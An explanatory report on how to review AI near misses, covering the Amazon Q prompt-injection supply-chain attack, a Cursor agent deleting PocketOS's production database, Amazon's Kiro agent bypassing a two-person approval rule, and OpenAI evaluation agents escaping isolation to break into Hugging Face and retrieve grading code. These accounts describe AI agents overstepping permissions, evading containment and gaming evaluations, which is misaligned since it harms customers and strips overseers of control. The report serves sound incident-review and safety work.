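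AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains why no data was lost. A hacker used an access token (a digital key) with overly broad permissions to add malicious code, which then went into a release automatically. The code reached users but was "unsuccessful in executing due to a syntax error". A syntax error, such as a missing bracket, keeps a computer from running the code.

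Amazon took a few days to state this as plainly. A copy of an earlier version of the bulletin survives, and AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) describes another earlier version.

| Text of the bulletin | What Amazon told customers |
|---|---|
| First published 23 July | Researchers had reported that someone "attempted" an unapproved change. It affected no production services or users. |
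| A later wording | Amazon had found and removed the unapproved code, which would not have worked because it was improperly formatted. |
| Updated 25 July | Amazon had distributed the malicious code with the extension, and a syntax error had stopped it from running. |

Anyone who read only AWS's first text could easily conclude that Amazon had blocked the attack before release. *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident database, contains that mistake. It states that "safeguards prevented actual damage", which Amazon's bulletin contradicts. The entry is labelled as AI-generated and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

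Accounts also differ on whether the code ran. A news article reproduced in mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025) mentions reports that it did run but caused no harm. Vulners' *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code* may reconcile them. The injected code started when the user opened the extension, but the syntax error stopped it before it could call the assistant. A user might therefore have seen signs of activity even though the assistant never received the instruction.

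The attack failed too early to show whether the assistant would have refused to delete the files, asked the user for permission, or obeyed. The lack of damage is therefore no evidence that the assistant is safe.

The hacker claimed to have broken the code on purpose to demonstrate Amazon's poor security, and told 404 Media that they could have done much more damage. Either the hacker's restraint prevented the harm or, if the claim is false, the hacker's mistake did. Amazon had not arranged for either and could not rely on them, so the harm was averted by luck. A more hostile or more careful attacker could have used the same token.

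Amazon said publicly that security was its "top priority", that it had "quickly mitigated" the problem, and that no customers' resources were affected. The newsletter Last Week in AWS called this "a lucky break being passed off as operational excellence". It also asked how Amazon could know that nobody had lost data, since the hacker's instruction put the record of deletions on the victim's own computer.

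The syntax error largely settles that question, because Amazon had no need to search its customers' computers if the code could not run. Anyone with a copy of version 1.84.0 can check whether the code could run, and the bulletin includes a digital fingerprint for identifying the right file. The evidence on cause is therefore stronger here than in the other three events.

Some safeguards limited the danger later. Amazon replaced the credentials, withdrew the bad version and released a clean one, which kept more people from installing the code. But the extension had reached users by then, and Last Week in AWS estimates that the bad version was the default for about two days. It is less clear how much harm was possible. The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach* lists a critic's questions for Amazon, including what else the token gave access to and how long the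 weakness had existed.

The attack prompted researchers at the security company Wiz to examine how other Amazon projects built their software. They found four with weak settings, according to Techzine's *CodeBreach enables takeover of AWS GitHub repositories*. An attacker could have used the flaw to take over code that, by Wiz's estimate, is installed in about two-thirds of cloud environments. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Wiz told Amazon in August 2025, and that Amazon fixed the flaw and added an approval step for untrusted builds. Wiz found the larger problem by looking at how the hacker got in, which reviewers would have had little reason to do if they had stopped once they knew no customers were affected.

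### The recovery of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The company's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that this took nine seconds.

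The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the agent found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It used an access token it had found, and PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed such deletions. The event closely resembles the invented password case, except that the credential here was valid.

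Harm did occur, because some of Crane's customers cannot operate without the software. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the database or any backups, but it later restored the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

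PocketOS had backups, but they did not protect it from this kind of mistake. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of losing its main database and a 1% chance of losing its backup. If the losses are independent, it will lose both in about one year in 10,000. But if a single command can delete both, the chance of losing both is at least the chance that someone sends that command.

Whether the recovery was planned depends on where Railway found the data. If it had kept a separate copy for emergencies, a safeguard limited the harm, even if PocketOS didn't know about the copy. If engineers salvaged the data from disks that hadn't yet been overwritten, luck limited it, because the same attempt a few days later might have failed. Railway's early pessimism suggests that the recovery wasn't routine, but this is weak evidence because the staff who first answer a customer may not know about every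 backup.

Railway's response to the incident is a better clue. It broadened an existing policy of waiting 48 hours before permanently deleting some data. The earlier policy apparently did not cover the kind of deletion the agent made, so it probably isn't what saved the database. Where the broader policy applies, Railway will be able to recover data by design, as long as the customer notices the loss within 48 hours. PocketOS noticed quickly because its customers depend on the database every day, but a company might not notice for weeks that an agent had deleted an old archive.

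People described the event very differently. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, another copy of Crane's post, by lifeof_jer, blamed "systemic failures" at two vendors. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* likewise faulted both the agent and Railway's system, which erased the backups with the database. After the recovery, The Verge joked that "everyone is vibe coding once again", meaning people had gone back to letting AI write their software. The agent could not have known that Railway would restore the data, so the recovery is no reason to judge the deletion less harshly.

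When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it produced a list of the safety rules it had broken. The Verge advises caution about the details because some come from the chatbot. A model can write a plausible but inaccurate explanation after the event. Railway's records of the command and the token would be better evidence of how the deletion happened.

Too much access also contributed to the Amazon Q attack and to another case in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). In 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent was fixing a bug when it inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A company with an approval rule therefore needs to check that its agents can't bypass it.

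### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in was itself harmful, so the incident was a near miss only in the sense that the agents might have done greater damage.

The independent evaluator METR investigated the agents' behaviour in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The isolation was a safeguard, and it failed. A single gap may explain most of the attack, because agents that can exchange messages can pass on what they learn, so the 700 agents do not necessarily represent 700 separate failures.

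METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal answer keys. This may have limited the damage, because agents with that aim have little reason to destroy a company's data. If so, Hugging Face was lucky, because nobody had given the agents that aim in order to protect the company. Agents with a different aim could have used the same access differently.

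The defenders may also have limited the damage by detecting the agents and cutting off their access, which would count as a safeguard if they had prepared for it. METR's finding about motive can't show which explanation is right, because defenders can also stop an intruder with modest aims. To find out, an investigator would need to know what the agents could still reach when they stopped, and whether they stopped because someone blocked them or because they had what they wanted.

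*AI #195* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of another episode, on 19 July, in which five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, which fits METR's account of their motive. The episode also means that barriers inside OpenAI had failed, so a lack of access can't explain why the agents did nothing worse on those machines.

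OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", but the phrase is an odd fit. A warning shot is meant to miss, whereas nobody had decided how much damage these agents would do, and the break-in had a victim, Hugging Face. A company can also call an event a warning without having established what limited the harm, which it needs to know before deciding which protections to trust.

In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Claims that harm was foreseeable are especially prone to hindsight bias, so the most useful evidence, as with Boisjoly's memo about Challenger, would be what OpenAI's staff wrote before July about isolating their agents.

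### What reporting rules ask about averted harm

Official rules could make companies record what stopped the harm while the evidence is fresh. The main rules on AI incidents mostly don't.

| Rule | Does it cover near misses? | Does it ask what averted the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions and incident monitor | Yes, as "hazards", which could plausibly lead to harm | The monitor's entry on Amazon Q has no field for it |
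| EU AI Act | No, a "serious incident" must have led to harm or to a breach of fundamental-rights law | No, it requires the provider to investigate an incident that has occurred |
| California's SB 53 | Only in part, when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Only in part, with the same definition as California | No |

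Under SB 53, a developer must report the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer could use the description to explain what prevented the harm, but the law doesn't require that. Developers normally have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York.

Two other European texts mention near misses. Under the EU's cybersecurity directive, organisations can report near misses voluntarily, and the term covers both prevented attacks and lucky escapes. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers who report a serious incident should include related patterns, such as data on earlier near misses. The regulator would therefore learn of those near misses only after a serious incident had occurred.

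Most of the four events would probably fall outside the mandatory AI rules. The EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and its incident-reporting duty for high-risk systems would not normally apply to a coding assistant. Neither the Amazon nor the PocketOS case involved the kind of injury or deception that California's definition requires.

It is harder to say whether California's law covers the Hugging Face break-in. The agents were supposed to be isolated but used an unsanctioned channel, which might count as deceiving the developer to get around its controls. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but this evaluation was meant to test cybersecurity skills. Regulators would also have to decide whether the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

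Even a broad definition doesn't guarantee a useful record. The OECD's monitor labelled the Amazon Q attack an "incident", although no actual damage occurred, according to the same entry. By the OECD's own definitions it was a hazard, so a researcher who searched only for hazards would miss it. The entry has fields for the industry, the people affected and the type of harm ("Economic/Property"). Its only statement about what prevented the damage is the mistaken sentence about safeguards.

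Researchers who build on public records can also leave out near misses. Wang and colleagues collected 950 possible cases of AI agents failing people and excluded 52 because the agent had caused no actual failure or harm. This made sense for a study of failures, but nobody can use the 695 incidents they kept to compare working safeguards with lucky escapes. They also found that incident reports rarely record approval requirements consistently, so even when an agent did cause harm, a reader often can't tell whether anyone was supposed to approve its actions first.

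## How to review an AI near miss without being misled by its outcome

A company should find out and record what stopped the harm while it still has the logs, because otherwise later readers of the incident report will have to guess. The six steps below are one way to do that, and the invented case of the expired password shows how they fit together. Researchers have tested some of the steps separately, mostly on students and online volunteers, but no published study appears to have tested the whole procedure, on AI incidents or any others.

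A review can't start until somebody recognises the event as a near miss and reports it. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* examined a database of anomaly reports from uncrewed NASA missions. People reported near misses more often when the organisation put more emphasis on safety and when the project was more important, and each factor changed the effect of the other. In follow-up laboratory experiments, both factors made people more likely to tell a near miss from a success.

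Messages from an organisation can have a similar effect. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) reports three studies in which subtle cues about accountability, the project's significance and caution about risk led MBA students and NASA managers and contractors to examine near misses more critically. Those near misses were lucky escapes, so criticism was appropriate, but more critical reviewers aren't necessarily more accurate. A cue that makes reviewers harsher about everything would also make them harsher about an event that a good safeguard stopped.

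### Step 1: Have some reviewers judge the decisions before they learn the outcome

Someone who knows the outcome should prepare a file that ends when the agent acts. In the password case, the file would contain the agent's instructions, its permissions, the names of the databases it could see, and the log up to the deletion command. It would leave out the server's reply and anything that hints at it, such as the incident's title or severity label. At least two reviewers then rate the agent's conduct and write down what they expect to happen next. Colleagues who know the outcome can start on the other steps.

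The best evidence for this step comes from *Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019). In its first wave of experiments, 266 undergraduates played a game for money in two roles, which we can call worker and boss. A worker could spend money to improve a boss's chance of winning a prize, and a random process then decided whether the boss won. The boss always saw exactly how much the worker had spent, and could pay to punish the worker.

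When bosses also knew whether they had won, they punished bad luck as heavily as a large drop in a worker's effort (1.4 standard deviations). Their punishments were twice as responsive to effort when they had to decide before learning the result.

A company has to withhold the outcome from reviewers, because asking them to ignore it probably won't work. In Brownback and Kuhn's experiment, nearly 90% of bosses looked at the result when looking was free, and 30% were willing to pay to see it. Third parties with no stake in the prize punished bad luck just as heavily as the bosses did, so using an outside auditor doesn't remove the need to withhold the outcome.

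The team under review shouldn't decide what the reviewers see. When workers controlled whether the boss learned the result in advance, they were nearly twice as likely to reveal good luck as bad luck, and this reduced their punishment. An engineering team that opens its report with "no data lost" may unintentionally influence a reviewer in the same way.

These were punishments in a game, and no published trial appears to have tested outcome-blind review of real incidents. The nearest evidence from professionals is the Dutch study, in which doctors approved of poor care for chest pain less often when they weren't told the outcome than when they were told it was good.

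Blinding will also be hard in a small company, where everyone may have heard about the incident. Even a reviewer who hasn't can guess from the request for a review that something happened. The company could borrow reviewers from another team and mix the file with ordinary logs from runs that ended badly as well as runs that ended well.

After recording their ratings, the reviewers should learn the outcome and have a chance to change them, since, as Baron and Hershey allow, an outcome can point to facts missing from the log. But a reviewer who changes a rating should have to justify it with a fact other than that the deletion failed.

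Comparing the near miss with a similar event that did harm may make outcome bias worse. Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming the outcome bias*, expected side-by-side comparison to reduce the bias but found the opposite. Their participants judged a person whose fair intentions led to a bad result, a person whose selfish intentions led to a good one, or both together. Those who judged both gave more weight to the results than those who judged only one. People recommending how to allocate funds to investment managers also showed more outcome bias when they compared managers directly.

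In the last of the five experiments, drawing attention to intentions before revealing the results helped people who were comparing cases. Reviewers could copy this by settling their verdict on the agent's conduct before anyone brings in another incident. They would consider the agent's instructions and the checks it made in place of a person's intentions, although the researchers tested only judgments of people.

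Francesca Gino, one of the paper's four authors, lost her post at Harvard in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct. She denies falsifying data. This paper is not among the four retracted papers at the centre of that case. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record where their data came from, the other three authors state that Sezer and Zhang collected and analysed all of this paper's data. This removes an obvious reason to doubt the results, but an independent replication would support them more strongly.

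### Step 2: Reconstruct the events up to the point where the harm stopped

Reviewers who know the outcome should build a timeline from the agent's instructions to whatever blocked the harm. At each point, they should note what could have stopped the event. This timeline is invented, like the rest of the case.

| Time | What happened | What could have stopped it there |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | An engineer tells the agent to clear old test data | An instruction that named the databases |
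| 14:03 | The agent lists the databases and finds two with similar names | A label on the live one |
| 14:05 | The agent picks the live database without checking | A look at which database customers were using |
| 14:06 | The agent sends the deletion command | An approval step, which the company doesn't have |
| 14:06 | The server rejects the command because the password expired at midnight | Nothing else stood between the command and the data |

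An access control rejected the dangerous command, but only after the event had passed every earlier point where a person or a check might have caught it. Someone who read only the last line of the timeline would see just the rejection.

Outcome bias seems to be worse when the record is incomplete. Ferguson (2025) compared coaches' ratings of professional football players after narrow wins and narrow losses. Coaches overreacted to the losses by sharply lowering players' ratings, and player turnover tripled. The ratings were more prone to outcome bias when coaches used less complete objective measures of performance. By analogy, a fuller log should give an incident reviewer less reason to rely on the outcome. However, a player's statistics are very different from an agent's log, and nobody appears to have tested this on incidents.

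What to record is still largely a matter of professional judgment. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, compared the data that military and civilian near-miss systems collect. It also consulted 13 experts from industries such as health care and construction, and 6 from the US armed services. Such a comparison can show what experienced people record, but not which details lead to better verdicts.

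For an AI agent, the record should probably include the exact version of the model, its instructions and permissions, every command with the system's reply, and the state of the controls at the time. Engineers should save all this before they repair anything, since replacing a password, for example, would change the conditions they need to study. The agent's explanation can suggest where to look, but as in the PocketOS case, the company's records are better evidence of what happened.

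### Step 3: Ask four questions about whatever stopped the harm

When something may have prevented harm, reviewers should ask whether anyone designed it to prevent that kind of harm, whether anyone had tested it for that purpose, whether it acted, and whether it would act again. The table gives the answers for four things that might have blocked the deletion.

| What blocked the deletion | Designed for this? | Tested for this? | Did it act? | Would it act again? | Verdict on cause |
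|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A required approval step | Yes | Yes, last month | Yes | Probably | Stopped by a safeguard |
| The expired password | No | No | Yes | On about one day in 90 | Stopped by chance |
| A database rule against deleting anything in use | No | No | Yes | Probably | Stopped by chance, but worth testing and keeping |
| A monitor's alert, which an engineer saw because they happened to be awake | Only the alert | Only the alert | Yes | Unknown | Mixed |

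Reviewers often give credit to controls that did nothing. The release gate that approved software for two weeks had a full set of checks, but many of them never ran. Reviewers should therefore look for a record that the control acted, such as the approver's refusal or the server's error message.

It is harder to tell whether whatever prevented the harm would do so again, since a long record of avoiding harm may depend on conditions that are about to change. Sandman gives an example from the 2014 Ebola outbreak, when two nurses at a Dallas hospital caught the virus from a patient. A lapse in infection control that is usually harmless with a less dangerous infection can be deadly with Ebola. Every nurse has seen lapses that infected nobody, and many conclude that the rules are "pretty forgiving", but those outcomes depended partly on the germs involved.

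Similarly, whether an agent's mistakes cause harm can depend on its surroundings. If it has confused databases ten times while working on disposable copies, the lack of harm so far is little evidence that it would be safe with access to the live database.

Nobody appears to have tested whether these questions improve reviewers' judgment. The hospital survey suggests that people can tell a safeguard from luck once someone describes what averted the harm, and the questions give reviewers a way to find out what averted it.

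### Step 4: Change the conditions and see whether the harm still stops

Reviewers should next consider what would have happened at another time, with different people on duty, or with slightly different inputs. Intuition is an unreliable guide to which changes matter. In two experiments, *Understanding “almost”* found that people judge that something "almost happened" when a small change to the cause of the actual outcome would have been enough to make it happen. A third experiment found that people's prior expectations also affect this judgment.

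Reviewers should start with the changes that happen most often in practice, which aren't always the smallest. If the server's clock had been a day slow, the password would still have worked, but server clocks are rarely wrong by a day. Replacing the agent's model with a cheaper one is a much larger change, yet companies do it often. In the office tasks described earlier, such a change made forbidden actions far more common.

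Reviewers of a human decision mostly have to imagine what would have happened under different conditions, but engineers can replay an AI agent's near miss in an isolated copy of the system. They use the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions, replace the customer records with made-up ones, and cut every connection to real systems. Then they change one condition, here by giving the agent a valid password. They need to run the replay many times because a language model can respond differently to the same instructions.

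Suppose that in 50 isolated replays with a valid password, the agent deletes the data 41 times and no control stops it. In the other nine, it checks which database is live and leaves that one alone. The observed deletion rate is 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 90%, so even at the low end, the agent usually deletes the database.

The engineers can also work out how much protection the expiring password gave. The password is valid on 89 days out of 90, so on a randomly chosen day these instructions have an 82% × 89/90, or about 81%, chance of leading to a deletion. Password expiry lowered the risk by less than one percentage point.

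The starting point of a replay determines what it measures. These replays begin with the engineer's instruction, so they estimate how often the whole set-up produces a deletion. If they began after the agent had picked the wrong database, the rate would probably be higher, and it would show only whether anything would stop the command after that.

Engineers can use the same copy to test a repair, but a short run of harmless replays can falsely reassure them, just as a lucky escape can. Suppose they add a monitor and see no deletions in another 50 replays. The true deletion rate could still be as high as about 6%, because at that rate 50 harmless replays in a row would happen about 5% of the time. They would need 299 harmless replays in a row to rule out a rate of 1% or more with the same confidence.

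The confidence interval covers only random variation between replays in this copy. The copy may differ from the original in ways that change the rate. The provider may have updated the model since the incident, or the live system may have been busier. The agent might also act more carefully if it could tell from obviously fake customer names that it was in a test.

Reviewers can check the copy by running some replays with the password still expired. The server should reject every deletion command, and the agent should send such commands about as often as in the other replays. If the server accepts one, something in the copy is wrong. Passing this check doesn't prove that the copy matches the live system. No published study appears to have tested how well replays of a near miss predict an agent's later behaviour.

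Replays are risky because engineers are deliberately running an agent that has already tried something dangerous. Isolation failed in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, so engineers should test the replay environment's isolation before they start the agent.

### Step 5: Give separate verdicts on conduct, safeguards and possible severity

A single grade such as "minor incident" lumps together what the agent did, how well the defences worked and how much harm was possible. Reviewers should give a separate verdict on each, with "mixed" and "unknown" among the options. In the password case, the verdicts change as the evidence comes in.

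| Verdict on | From the result alone | From the log | After the replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's conduct | Minor error | Poor, because it never checked which database was live | Poor and typical, because it made the same mistake in 41 of 50 replays |
| Safeguards | "Access controls held" | None acted, and an expired password blocked the command | None stopped any of the 41 deletions |
| Possible severity | None | Loss of every live customer record, with recovery from backups unknown | The same, until somebody tests the backups |

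The log is enough to show that the agent acted carelessly and that luck prevented the harm, but not whether the mistake was a rare lapse. If the agent had deleted the copy in only 1 of 50 replays, a rate of 2% with an interval of about 0.4% to 10.5%, the company would still need to protect the database but might reasonably keep using the agent for other work. At 82%, the company should take away the agent's access before anyone renews the password.

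Some institutions deliberately let results affect their judgments. Brownback and Kuhn note that in Oregon the minimum sentence is 10 years for attempted aggravated murder and 25 years for murder. Lawmakers may have reasons to punish a failed attempt less severely, but a company trying to prevent the next deletion has no such reason to go easier on an agent whose attempt failed.

Separate headings alone won't remove outcome bias, just as writing about the diagnostic process didn't remove it for the Dutch supervisors. The verdict on conduct should therefore start from the ratings of the reviewers who didn't know the outcome.

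Reviewers also need to stop one lucky result from shaping an agent's general reputation. In another of Brownback and Kuhn's experiments, people saw a worker's effort and luck in one round, then guessed the worker's average effort across all rounds. Bad luck lowered their guesses as much as a 0.25 standard deviation drop in observed effort. Replays give a company better evidence for deciding how far to trust the agent elsewhere.

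"Unknown" is an honest verdict when there isn't enough evidence, as in the case of the Chinese ship, but it shouldn't count as a pass. The company should assign someone to find the answer and, if the missing fact could determine whether the agent's access is safe, keep that access restricted in the meantime.

Reviewers may also disagree about how alarming the event was. Dillon asks which view would prevail if people who had experienced resilient near misses shared their views with people who had experienced vulnerable ones, but leaves the question for future research. Until someone answers it, reviewers should write down their verdicts separately before they meet, so that a confident colleague can't influence them. The final record should include any remaining disagreement.

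### Step 6: State the harm that was possible in the summary

Many people will read only the summary, so it should state the harm that was possible and what prevented it. A summary of the password case might read: "The agent tried to delete the live customer database. An expired password blocked the command, and no safeguard against such deletions took effect. In 50 replays with a valid password, the agent deleted a test copy 41 times. We don't yet know whether our backups would have restored the records."

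The main support for this step comes from the hurricane and oil-drilling experiments, in which details of the harm that nearly happened counteracted the reassurance of a lucky escape. Other remedies have focused on the risk itself. For example, the second experiment in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* tested whether messages about a hazard's risk could offset the influence of near misses. Dillon has since argued that facts about costs and probabilities may not be enough, because people interpret them in light of their own near misses. People reassured by a lucky escape may also need information about possible harm.

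Research on weather warnings gives some reason for doubt. *Is storm surge scary* compared two messages about storm surge, the rise in sea level that a storm causes, with messages about wind or flooding. Neither storm-surge message raised people's perception of risk or their intention to evacuate, even in more dangerous areas. Having evacuated for Hurricane Sandy was the strongest predictor of that intention.

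That study measured intentions, but a field experiment during real weather events had a similar result. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* randomly assigned people to receive either a standard warning describing only the weather or one that also described its likely impacts. Describing the impacts did not lead more people to change their behaviour. People responded more when the warning came closer to the event, which suggests that fear of an immediate threat was an important motive.

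These results don't directly contradict the near-miss experiments, because the warnings were about approaching storms, not earlier escapes. But they suggest that a vivid summary may have little effect on a manager who reads it weeks later and feels no immediate danger. It is probably safer to tie the possible harm to a decision someone has to make now, for example by writing "Do not renew this password until the agent has lost its right to delete databases." Nobody appears to have tested summaries of this kind on managers responsible for AI systems.

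Sandman recommends telling people how often the behaviour leads to an accident, provided the figure is known and high enough to justify a warning. The replay figure can be used this way in the password case, because "41 of 50" makes it hard to believe that such mistakes usually have no consequences.

Sandman also advises emphasising how lucky people were and playing down how well they coped. This may suit a safety talk about a lucky escape, but it could mislead readers of an incident summary, who also need to know when a safeguard worked.

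### The costs of over-correcting

A company that describes every blocked command as a possible catastrophe will soon have trouble getting anyone to listen. If it sends out 200 alarming summaries a month and only 4 require action, staff can ignore the other 196 without consequence, and many will learn to ignore the 4 that matter as well. This alarm fatigue can leave the company less alert than it was before it started reviewing near misses.

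Excessive warnings are often hard to recognize beforehand. During the Ebola outbreak, Sandman writes, several airline passengers had to leave their planes because they had flu-like symptoms and some connection to Africa, "however remote". All had tested negative by the time he wrote. Most experts called these false alarms, but Sandman points out that this judgment would change in hindsight if a traveller ever infected other passengers.

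If a full review takes 20 hours and a company has 40 near misses a month, reviewing them all would take 800 hours a month, or about five people working full time. The company will have to choose which to review, and choosing the events that did the most harm would bring back outcome bias. It would do better to give priority to dangerous actions that only chance or the last safeguard stopped. It should also review a random sample of the others, in case somebody has mistaken luck for a safeguard.

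Raw counts of near misses are a poor guide to which agent needs attention. An agent with ten near misses in 10,000 tasks may be safer than one with five in 500. Sandman makes a similar point about accidents, asking whether a tank that exploded had more near misses than the tanks that didn't.

Blame can also stop people from reporting near misses at all. A verdict of "poor conduct" on an AI agent can reflect on the engineer who gave it access, and that engineer may be the only person who noticed the failed deletion. Dillon and colleagues found that cues about accountability made people examine near misses more critically, but the same cues could discourage someone who expects to be held responsible. In Brownback and Kuhn's study, workers could expect punishment for bad luck and tended to hide it.

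The company can reduce this risk by keeping the review separate from decisions about pay or discipline, and by not treating a report as an admission of fault. The hospital research also found that staff who felt safer speaking up were more willing to report close calls. Reviewers can still call the access settings dangerous without punishing the person who reported them.

Reviewers who have learned to distrust harmless outcomes may start treating a working safeguard's catches as failures. Suppose an approval step stops 95 out of 100 dangerous commands. A team that sees many alarming requests reaching the approvers might conclude that the step isn't working and replace it with an automatic monitor that stops 80. The number of dangerous commands getting through would then rise from 5 in every 100 to 20.

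Separate verdicts help prevent this mistake. If an engineer had rejected the deletion at a tested approval step, the verdict on the agent's conduct would still be "poor" and the possible severity still high, but the verdict on the safeguard would be "worked". The company should then restrict or retrain the agent and keep the approval step. It should also check that each approver has time to read requests properly.
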